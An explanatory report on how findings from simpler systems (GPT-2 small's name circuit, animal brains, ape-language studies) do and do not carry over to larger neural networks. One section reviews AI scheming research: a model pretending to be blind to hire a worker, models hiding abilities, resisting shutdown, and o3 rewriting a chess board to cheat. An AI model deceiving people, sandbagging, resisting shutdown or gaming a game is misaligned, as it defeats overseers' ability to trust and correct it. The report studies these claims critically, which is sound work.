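# What simpler systems can and cannot show about the internal mechanisms of neural networks

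## The inference from simple systems to complex ones

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted by a training procedure, not from rules written by a programmer. Nobody can read off from these numbers how a large network arrives at a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find the mechanism, meaning the set of interacting parts that produces a given behaviour. Its researchers often begin with something simpler than the network they care about, such as an animal brain, a small network with an artificial task, an older language model, or a stripped-down copy. They then use what they find there to draw conclusions about the complex system. In this report, the simpler system is the source system and the complex one is the target system.

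Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". English speakers finish it with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how. They found 26 components that together carry out a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, output the one left over. Such a set of components, which reproduces most of a network's performance on one task, is a *circuit*. Now suppose someone notices that a frontier model, among the largest and most capable of its day, also answers "Mary", and concludes that it too works by discarding the repeated name. The inference runs like this:

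1. The source system produces behaviour B by mechanism M.
2. The target system also produces B.
3. Source and target are alike in the respects that matter to how a system produces B.
4. So the target system produces B by M.

This is an argument from analogy, and its conclusion can be false even when the known likenesses are real. The conclusion would follow if premise 3 covered every respect that fixes the mechanism, but nobody has a list of those respects. Counting likenesses is not enough either, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments obey the same formal rules, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. An analogy can also be used to suggest a hypothesis to test. Benjamin Franklin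 listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, and ended with "Let the experiment be made." Used this way, the analogy makes the GPT-2 circuit the first thing to look for in the frontier model.

Researchers test premise 1 inside the source by disabling or swapping components and by looking for rival mechanisms that would fit the same results. They test premise 2 by measuring the target's behaviour. To support premise 3, they need to state what the two systems are supposed to share and why systems that share it should also share the mechanism. The history of comparing brains and animals is relevant to premise 3, as are measurements of how similarly two systems represent things. When researchers can examine the target's internals, they can test the conclusion directly. They can look for a small model's circuit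 in a large one, study a task such as addition in toy networks and then in larger ones, check a simplified copy against its original, or compare a model trained to misbehave with one that misbehaves without such training.

### The parts of a network, and ways to intervene on them

GPT-2 small has about 124 million *weights*, or parameters, which set the strength of its internal connections. The weights start as random values, which are determined by a number called the *random seed*. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training then changes the weights of a large language model. The model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds have the same design but different weights. *Activations*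 are the numbers that a network computes from a particular input. Changing "Mary" to "Anna" in the input changes the activations but not the weights.

Like most current language models, GPT-2 small is a *transformer*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, up through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes every component as taking its input from the stream and adding its output back into it. At the second "John", for instance, some components add a signal that this name has occurred before, and components in later layers use the signal.

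*Attention heads* carry information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. At the final "to", the heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers give on average 0.59 of their attention to "Mary" and copy the name forward. *Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons* make up the other part of each layer and work on one token at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the token's stream and adds a fixed list of numbers to it, scaled by the strength of the response. For example, a neuron might respond to words for shops and raise the scores of things people buy there.

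The network uses the last stream to compute *logits*, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts them into probabilities. In GPT-2 small, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John".

A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "this name is a repeat". To look for this feature, a researcher can use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations from many sentences to distinguish repeated names from new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

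*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Wang and colleagues first tried setting outputs to zero, which gave noisy results, and then replaced each output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name is repeated. Ablation can still mislead, for example when spare heads take over after the usual ones are removed. In *activation patching*, researchers record a head's activation on a sentence in which Mary gives something, insert it into the run in which John does, and measure how far the output moves from "Mary" towards "John".

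With these tools, Wang and colleagues gave premise 1 fairly good support. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full network's performance. If the network follows the three-step procedure, it should also make mistakes when both names are repeated, because discarding repeated names no longer singles out the right one. When they added a sentence that mentions Mary again, the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But they also searched for weak spots and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole network very differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the original logit difference. Something outside the 26 heads can evidently do part of the task. They also left the MLP neurons unexplained, although the network fails the task without them.

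### What a system computes, how, and where

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the measure of performance. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports its accuracy on the task as 79.7%. Anyone who claims that a frontier model "also does it" has to choose one of these measures and apply it to both systems.

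If the scores do match, they show what the system computes, but not which algorithm it uses or which physical parts carry it out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) separates these three questions, following the neuroscientist David Marr. A cash register, for example, computes sums, but it could do so in decimal, binary or even Roman numerals. If it works in decimal, adding the last digits first and carrying, its parts could be gears or silicon.

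*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network's behavior can leave its mechanism undetermined. The paper constructs two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which the signal runs along a chain. At the delay after which the output appears, both respond to any input with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 between the two networks in about 17 trials.

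That pair was constructed, but training can also produce different solutions to the same task. The same team trained 30 networks to track whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd or an even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then swapped in activations from a different string and looked for the smallest set of swapped units that made the network give the other string's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

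They ran a similar test on the Mary-and-John task, using GPT-2 small and five other models of the same design, trained with one recipe from five different random seeds. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Redirecting the answer required swapping at least three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. Under a stricter threshold, even those five differ, with some needing two heads and some three. Wang and colleagues' count of 26 is higher because they asked which set of heads can do the whole task on its own, not how few can redirect the answer. The parts therefore differ between models, though all six might still discard the repeated name.

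The evidence that the algorithm can also differ is weaker. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) took three language models with about a billion active parameters each and ablated their attention heads in groups, defined by where the heads attend. Pythia 1B lost 82 percentage points of accuracy without the heads that attend to the preceding token. OLMo 1B lost 32 points without the heads that suppress the repeated name, and OLMoE 1B-7B lost 18 without its name movers. In Pythia, removing the heads that look like name movers did no harm. These results suggest that the models rely on different kinds of heads, though the ranking depends partly on the measure. For example, removing OLMoE's suppressing heads left its top answer the same on nearly every prompt but reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

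### Which likenesses count

Xu's three models are all transformers trained to predict the next token, and all prefer "Mary" to "John" on more than 99% of prompts. Most people would cite these similarities first in support of premise 3, but they were not enough to determine which heads matter most. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, also required that the shared properties be causally connected to the property one wants to infer. That is probably too strict as a general rule, since Franklin had no causal account of lightning, but it is the right requirement for a claim about mechanisms.

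It also leads to a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, presents it as a dilemma. The step from the source to the target can't be justified without the right tests in the target, but once those tests are available, the source seems unnecessary. *Models and mechanisms* adds that, because some differences between the two will always remain, an account of extrapolation must explain how the step can be justified even when some of those differences are causally relevant.

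Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers may not run the experiment on people. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxify the compound very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better guide to humans. Trott notes a weakness in this evidence, which is that some of the comparisons set human cells in a dish against cells in living rats. The same approach would work for the name circuit. A researcher could begin by checking whether some late heads in the frontier model copy names and whether an earlier signal about repetition steers them, without mapping the whole model.

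The circle is easier to escape with networks than with animals. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation and alter any component, so the main obstacles are the labour involved and companies that keep their weights private. How much the inference relies on premise 3 then depends on the kind of source.

Of the simpler systems, a simplified copy of the target is the most like it. One example is GPT-2 small with every head outside the circuit held at its average. Researchers can measure its *faithfulness*, which is how closely it reproduces the full network. Even a close fit can misrepresent a system's internal mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues fitted substitute networks that predicted a system's responses almost perfectly, but 1% of the fits gave a measure of its internal integration that was off by more than 20%. These rare errors occurred near a point where the measure jumps.

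A smaller or earlier model of the same kind resembles a larger or later one in its design and training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and GPT-2 small may differ from a frontier model in all three. Wang and colleagues also made a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. As in GPT-2 small, a small number of heads act directly on the output, but some of them attend to neither name, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complex behaviour.

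A toy model is a small network with an artificial task whose correct computation is known. The 30 odd-or-even networks are toy models, and they were small enough for the researchers to test every possible set of hidden units. But they are unlike language models, because they are not transformers and have never processed text.

Animals and brains are even less like neural networks, since they share neither ancestry nor building material with them. Any likeness has to come from convergence, meaning that similar demands independently produced similar solutions. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (colah, 2021), a self-described rough note, offers suggestive cases. It reports repeatedly finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had found before, most recently neurons in the image-and-text model CLIP that mirror a famous result about the brain. The note also cautions that two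 networks forming the same internal circuit is a much more specific kind of convergence than the popular examples, which mostly involve two animals arriving at the same ability, as dolphins and bats did with echolocation. It is closer to the same mutation arising twice.

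## What comparing brains and animals revealed about mind, and where it misled

### Homology and convergence

A bat's wing and a human hand contain the same bones in the same order, although bats use them to fly and people use them to grasp. A fly's wing does the same job as a bat's wing but has no bones. In 1843 the British anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function" (quoted in Brigandt, *Homology*), and an analogue as a part that has the same function as a part of another animal. So the bat's wing is a homologue of the hand and an analogue of the fly's wing.

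Owen's definition requires a way to recognise the same organ after its shape and use have changed. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, a French anatomist, had relied on position, because a bone may change in size and form but usually keeps the same neighbours. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had relied on development, tracing two adult organs back through the embryo to see whether they grew from the same precursor. An insect's air tubes and a vertebrate's windpipe both conduct air, but they develop differently, so von Baer denied that they are the same organ.

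Neither method explains why a hand and a wing should share a plan. Owen appealed to an archetype, an ideal pattern behind all vertebrates, which Charles Darwin reinterpreted as a real ancestor. In the *Origin of Species*, Darwin compared the human hand with the limbs of the mole, horse, porpoise and bat, and remarked that the bones of the arm and forearm are never transposed. In the 1859 wording, available on Darwin Online, he proposed that an "ancient progenitor" of all mammals already had limbs on this pattern, and that its descendants could lengthen or shorten the bones without disturbing the framework.

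Darwin's theory gave homology its modern meaning of likeness between two structures that comes from their descent from one structure in a common ancestor. Convergent structures are alike but evolved separately. The difference matters for premise 3, the claim that source and target are alike in the respects that count. If two limbs descend from one limb, an anatomist who finds a certain nerve in one has some reason to look for it in the other, even if the limbs now do different jobs. If two wings are convergent, she can expect them to share only what flight requires, such as a surface that produces lift.

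According to Brigandt, Darwin's followers went on identifying homologies by position and development, and drew the family tree afterwards. Biologists today still begin with form and position, as NCSE's *Icon 3 — Homology* notes. This practice answers an objection by R. John Ellis, reported in Evolving Thoughts' *Homology* (2010), that defining homology by descent makes it useless as evidence for descent. Researchers studying neural networks can work in the same order, first establishing that two circuits match and then asking why.

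Features that are homologous at one level may not be at another. Brigandt points to organs that are homologous in two species although they develop through different processes or with different genes. The forelimbs of bats and birds are homologous because both inherited them from a common ancestor, but their wings are convergent because each lineage evolved them separately. Two networks have something like common descent only when developers train both further from the same weights. GPT-2 small and the five similar models that He, Wu and colleagues tested started from separate random weights, so if all six discard the repeated name to arrive at "Mary", they converged on that method.

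### The squid axon and the nerve impulse

The squid's giant axon is the nerve fibre that triggers its escape jet. It is thick enough to thread a wire down the inside, which nobody could do with a mammal's nerve fibres. In the summer of 1947, in Plymouth, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley began a series of experiments on it to find out how a fibre produces an impulse, a brief swing in the voltage across its membrane that travels along the fibre. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* traces these experiments up to their Nobel Prize in 1963.

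In an intact fibre the voltage and the currents change each other within thousandths of a second, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Hodgkin and Huxley used a feedback circuit, the voltage clamp, to hold the voltage at a chosen value while they recorded the current. This let them separate a sodium current, which rises fast and then shuts itself off, from a potassium current that rises later. They fitted equations to both. *CellExcite* gives the general form:

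C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter injects. The terms in between are the sodium current, the potassium current and a steady leak. Each term multiplies a maximum conductance g by the difference between V and E, the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the sodium and potassium conductance is available. Each moves towards a target value, and both the target and the speed depend on V.

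The impulse occurs because m changes faster than h and n. A small rise in voltage quickly raises m. Sodium conductance is proportional to the cube of m, so an increase in m from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the conductance by 729 if h stays the same. Sodium flows in, raising the voltage and m further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

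Hodgkin and Huxley took their constants from clamped membrane, which cannot produce an impulse. They then calculated how a free axon should behave, and obtained the impulse's shape, its threshold and the recovery period after it. They calculated a conduction speed of 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. This is better evidence for their equations than a curve fitted to impulses would have been, because the equations could have failed to predict the impulse.

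Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current*, warned that their experiments were unlikely to give definite information about molecular events. They offered only to exclude some theories and show that others were consistent with the data. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers refers to ion channels, the proteins that let sodium and potassium through the membrane.

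The form of the explanation carried over well to other animals. According to CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle, are based on it. When Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille set out to show that the currents run through protein pores, or channels, Armstrong worked on squid axons and Hille on frog nerve. Hille recalls, "The key answers were the same". The explanation carried over partly because squid, frogs and mammals all inherited such channels from a common ancestor.

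Researchers had to measure the constants again for each kind of membrane. *Ion Channel Density Regulates Switches between Regular and Fast Spiking in Soma* lists the values for three models with similar equations:

| Membrane | Sodium activation is half complete at | Potassium activation is half complete at | Leak conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon | −22 mV | −15 mV | 10 S/m² |
| Frog myelinated axon | −26 mV | −32 mV | 303 S/m² |
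| Hippocampal neuron | −11 mV | −8 mV | 2.3 S/m² |

The membranes also behave differently. Changing channel density can switch the hippocampal neuron between regular and fast spiking, but has no such effect in either axon. *From Squid to Mammals with the HH Model* (Krouchev, Rattay and colleagues, 2015) varied one constant, the voltage at which sodium activation is half complete. The equations then produced several behaviours that the original equations lack, including more than one stable state under the same conditions.

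The list of parts drawn from the squid was also too short. Two currents and a leak were enough to explain the impulse in a short piece of axon cut off from the rest of its neuron. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* estimates that mammals have more than 50 genes for the pore-forming parts of voltage-gated channels. Mammalian neurons use this variety to control the shape of the impulse.

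Even the squid model turned out to be wrong in places. Clay reports in *Axonal excitability revisited* that newer formulations describe both currents more accurately than the originals. The 1952 constants are also not the only ones that work. *Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model* treats them as one region in a wider physiologically plausible range. This is an instance of degeneracy, which also occurs in the crab's stomach circuit. So the equations predicted the impulse well even though some of their components were inaccurate and others could have had different values. Someone who looks for GPT-2 small's three-step name procedure in another model will probably have to search for the heads again, and may find additional ones.

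### The triune brain

Paul MacLean, an American neuroscientist, tried to explain the whole human mind by comparing human and animal brains. From the 1960s on, he described the human brain as three brains that evolution had added one on top of another. He attributed instinct and ritual to the innermost, "reptilian" brain, which consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that help select and control movements. He attributed emotion to the limbic system of the early mammals, which lay around the reptilian brain, and reasoning to the neocortex on top. MacLean had experimental evidence for part of this. When he damaged part of the basal ganglia in squirrel monkeys, they stopped making a ritual display that they normally direct at other monkeys.

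MacLean had to treat living lizards as stand-ins for the ancestors of mammals to get from this result to a reptilian brain inside the human one. In their 1969 paper *Scala Naturae*, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this reasoning throughout comparative psychology, where researchers were testing fish, rats and monkeys and reading the scores as stages in the evolution of human intelligence. But no living fish or rat is an ancestor of ours. The lineages that led to lizards and to mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and both have kept changing, so a trait of living lizards may have evolved after the split. Finding out whether the common ancestor had the trait requires comparing many species to see where on the family tree it occurs.

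Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen added the anatomical objection in 2020, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. All vertebrates have the same major brain divisions, including a forebrain. In mammals, evolution enlarged, shrank and rewired these existing parts rather than adding a new brain on top of a reptile's. Cesario and his colleagues also rejected the accompanying view that an old animal part of the mind struggles against a new rational one, and complained that psychologists still build theories of self-control on it.

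MacLean's monkey experiments are still evidence that the basal ganglia take part in a display. They provide very little evidence about an ancestral reptile, and they don't show that the human basal ganglia work independently of the cortex. In mammals, the basal ganglia and cortex exchange signals in loops, so damage to either can disturb behaviour that depends on both.

### The bird forebrain

A similar ladder led neuroscientists to underrate birds. The mammalian neocortex has six layers of cells, while the basal ganglia underneath are clumps without layers. Most of a bird's forebrain also looks like clumps, and around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger concluded that it consisted mainly of enlarged basal ganglia. The standard names came to reflect his conclusion. Anatomists called large regions the hyperstriatum and the neostriatum, after the striatum, the biggest part of the basal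 ganglia. Because they thought the basal ganglia controlled instinctive behavior, they saw birds as acting mainly on instinct.

From the 1960s on, researchers collected evidence that did not depend on what the tissue looked like. Chemical stains that mark the striatum in mammals marked only a small region low in the bird's forebrain. Anatomists traced fibres and found that signals from the eyes and ears reached the supposed striatum by routes resembling those into the mammalian cortex. Genes active in the developing pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, were also active in the disputed regions of bird embryos. In 2004 and 2005 an international group of neuroscientists replaced the old names with names such as hyperpallium and nidopallium. Under the new interpretation, about three quarters of the bird's forebrain is pallium. The old interpretation had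 been hard to reconcile with the toolmaking of New Caledonian crows.

The renaming left open whether any part of the bird's pallium is homologous to the neocortex in particular. Three papers in *Science* in early 2025 addressed that question by measuring gene activity in single cells. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. They argued that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals evolved convergently, because the circuits work in similar ways but their neurons arise at different times and in different regions of the embryo.

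Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. They also found that two regions of the chicken's pallium begin in different places but come to resemble each other in gene activity late in development. Similarity in the adult can therefore mislead about origin, even within one brain. When Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses, excitatory neurons in one region of the bird's pallium resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

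These results are compatible if one considers each level separately. Birds and mammals inherited a pallium and many cell types, and some of the circuits they built from them seem to have converged. Whether birds "have a cortex" therefore depends on which level one means. Whatever the answer, Edinger was wrong to infer from the missing layers that birds lack intelligence, because crows are intelligent without them.

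### From behaviour to mind

Inferences about animal minds reverse the usual direction, with humans as the source system. George Romanes, a younger associate of Darwin's, explained the reasoning in *Animal Intelligence* in 1882. Each of us knows which thoughts and feelings go with our own actions, and we assume that other people who act as we do have similar ones. Romanes thought the same inference applied to animals. He relied heavily on stories about clever animals that correspondents sent him. He tried to select trustworthy observers, but even a trustworthy observer may not know how the animal learned what it did.

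Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, watched his fox terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate. The dog would put his head through the railings, and one day he happened to lift the latch. Over the following weeks he made fewer wasted movements, until he went straight to the latch. A visitor who saw only the end result might have thought that Tony understood latches.

Morgan's canon forbids explaining an animal's activity by "higher psychological processes" if lower ones can fairly account for it (1903 edition, quoted in Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*). In practice, Buckner explains, the lower processes are usually reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning, and experimenters try to devise a problem that an animal could not solve with these alone.

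Morgan based the canon on evolution, though people often take it for an application of Occam's razor. If mental faculties develop in order, an animal may have the lower ones without the higher, so behaviour that the lower ones can produce is no evidence for the higher. He remarked that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour might well be that it reasons as we do, and that simplicity does not guarantee truth. Once there is independent evidence that an animal has a higher faculty, the canon allows using that faculty to explain its other behaviour.

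The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that parsimony alone does not favour the lower mental process. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both hide food from rivals, and that humans do it by working out what the rival can see. Explaining the chimpanzee's behaviour by learned association keeps its mind simpler, but also assumes that two closely related species produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms, when both could have inherited one from a common ancestor. Which explanation is more parsimonious depends on whether one counts the chimpanzee's mental faculties or the evolutionary changes required.

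Sober's argument requires a common ancestor that plausibly had the behaviour already. Separately trained networks have no such ancestor, so counting evolutionary changes gives no reason to think they share a mechanism. Morgan's weaker point still applies to networks. If two mechanisms would both produce a result, that result is not evidence for the more sophisticated one.

Too much caution can also make researchers miss complex cognition. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts how behaviourists studied lever-pressing while naturalists attributed behaviour in the wild to instinct, so neither group looked for beliefs or intentions. Later, researchers found complex cognition in apes, then in crows and parrots, and most recently in octopuses and honey bees. The canon is a rule about what not to conclude from weak evidence, and it doesn't cover how hard to look for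 better evidence.

### Signing apes and scheming models

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Washoe learned 132 signs within a few years and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 her teacher, Francine Patterson, had declared that language was no longer unique to humans.

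Washoe's "water bird" looks like a new compound word. But Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, noted that both water and a bird were in front of her, so she may have named one and then the other. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and nobody had recorded that.

Terrace hoped to convince people who still doubted earlier studies. He raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and, unlike his predecessors, recorded the interactions between Nim and his trainers in a form he could analyse statistically. In the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they expected from him. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Nim's longer utterances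 also lacked syntax. One string of 16 signs began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and continued in the same way. An animal that had learned only that signing brings food could have produced it. After Terrace published his negative results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

The philosopher Peter Singer objected that Terrace was ignoring later research. Terrace replied in the *New York Review of Books* that he knew the research and regarded most of it as gossip that rested on "anecdotal logic". Terrace's best-known target was Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, who worked with the bonobo Kanzi. According to The Ethics Blog, one researcher did succeed in getting apes to acquire language, by not trying to teach them at all. If that is right, Terrace's analysis of Nim shows only that a certain kind of training failed, not that apes can't acquire any language.

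Better tests can still leave the wider conclusion uncertain. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) describes trials in which Kanzi kept track of imaginary juice as an experimenter poured and emptied it, and identified which of two jars had lost its imaginary grape. A choice between two jars has a known chance level, so these trials avoid the problem with "water bird". But Kanzi had been trained to use symbols for objects, which may have made him better at communicating or may have created the ability to keep track of imaginary objects. Either way, his success is weak evidence about wild apes.

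Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, told this history because they saw the same mistakes in research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. As of July 2025, their complaint was that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used language that went beyond their results. They did not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

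GPT-4 had a researcher's help in the much-repeated anecdote in which it reportedly hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle and pretended to be blind. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Missing controls are a bigger problem than anecdotes for inferring a mechanism. In one experiment, models told to answer dangerous questions wrongly did so. The experimenters presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions.

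Summerfield and colleagues also suggested a control for experiments in which a model resists shutdown after conflicting instructions. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the original result may be about contradictory instructions rather than self-preservation. They accepted some other findings. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program, which they thought was enough to say that it often cheats. But they objected to the same study's definition of hacking, which also included unexpected moves, because an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

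A researcher who took part in several of the criticised experiments agreed that more rigour was needed but argued that different claims require different controls. Showing that a model tends to misbehave requires a control, because the right instructions can produce almost any tendency. One demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. And if a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes the claim, whatever its cause. He also defended words such as "belief" and "goal", arguing that they can accurately describe the character a model plays, and that the usual assistant is a character whose conduct matters to everyone who uses it. Another researcher added that strategic deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe something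 the deceiver does not.

The reply is persuasive about capabilities and violations of rules, but a single violation does not show what mechanism produced it. The defence of mental language has the same limit, because the description "the assistant wants to avoid shutdown" may predict what a model does next without identifying any part of the network that represents shutdown.

### Comparisons that are unfair to the machine

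The ape-language researchers gave their animals too much credit. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* that critics of neural networks often make the opposite mistake. He calls it anthropofabulation, which means judging a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human ability. In tests of social intelligence, for example, experimenters have let children sit on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas, so any advantage the children showed may have come from the setting.

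Buckner's clearest case involving networks is the complaint that they need too much data, which undercounts the data a child receives. Image classifiers have trained on a database of 14 million labelled pictures, while a child seems to learn what a toy looks like from one encounter. But human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provide 6,000 to 7,200 views from changing angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. In his shorter draft, Buckner suggests that those ten minutes should fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples.

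This estimate is rough, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and nobody knows how much each one adds to learning. It also narrows other gaps less. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played over 100 million games against versions of itself. Buckner estimates that Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life, which would mean AlphaGo had played at least 2,000 times as many.

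Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, raise a similar problem. In a well-known case, changes too slight for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Critics concluded that such networks don't recognise objects as we do. Buckner points out that the network had to pick a label from a fixed list, while people could describe the images freely. When people were shown meaningless images and also had to pick from a list, they predicted the network's labels with high accuracy. Perhaps the network's label shows what an image resembles, and the network has no way to indicate that the image isn't really of that thing. That would explain the labels for meaningless images better than the gibbon label, since the altered picture still looks like a panda to people.

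Buckner says he is not trying to prove that networks and human minds are deeply similar. Even if an objection to the similarity fails, the similarity still needs its own evidence. For example, even if people can learn to predict a network's labels, that doesn't show that they process the image by the same steps as the network.

### Checks for comparisons between networks

Edinger's names for the parts of the bird brain lasted about a century, and for much of that time they made his conclusion look like an observation. The term "name mover" could have the same effect, since Pythia did not depend on the heads that fit that description. It is safer to call such a head in a new model "a head that attends to names" until someone has ablated it.

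Developers do not normally build a new model by adding layers to an old one, so there is no reason to expect GPT-2 small's circuits to survive in the early layers of a frontier model. The two models are not related in the way the human brain was once said to be built on top of a lizard's brain. They are two cases to compare, and a few more cases help a great deal. Looking for the same circuit in models that differ in size, design and training data can show which of these it depends on. Models that lack the circuit deserve as much attention as those that have it.

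Before crediting a model with the three-step name procedure, a researcher should also check whether a simpler rule would get the same score. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the right answer happens to be the first name, so a model that always repeated the first name would pass. It would fail if the sentence opened with "When John and Mary" instead. The researcher should choose such variations in advance and report every result, because a few impressive completions are no better evidence than the "water bird" example.

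Even after a good score on these variations, it would still be useful to run a test like Hodgkin and Huxley's, in which measurements from one situation predict what happens in another. One could measure how strongly each head pushes towards either name in ordinary sentences, then calculate how often the model should go wrong when both names occur twice, before running those sentences. If people are compared with the model, they need the same sentences and choice of answers, and their mistakes must be counted too.

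## Stating what is supposed to be the same, and why

Anyone who claims that a frontier model arrives at "Mary" the same way GPT-2 small does has to say what is the same in both. They have to describe the heads by something other than their numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small again from another seed, there would be no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to copy names.

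### Five ways for two circuits to match

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a claim might carry over. He takes the idea from neuroscience. No two brains have identical cells, so neuroscientists match cells between brains by gene expression, connections or timing. The claims below illustrate his axes using the heads that copy names, and are not findings.

| Axis | What has to match | Example claim |
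|---|---|---|
| Functional | The effect on the output | In both models, ablating these heads removes the preference for the right name |
| Developmental | When the heads appear in training | In both models, the heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, counted from the bottom or as a fraction of the depth | In both models, the heads lie about three quarters of the way up |
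| Relational | The connections to other parts | In both models, earlier heads that mark the repeated name steer these heads |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | In both models, the heads' weights fall in the same region of the space of possible weights |

A researcher can test each claim separately, and some may be true while others are false. Trott thinks only the functional claim is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Confirming the others can add confidence, because two circuits that have the same effect, form at the same time and connect to similar parts are less likely to match by accident.

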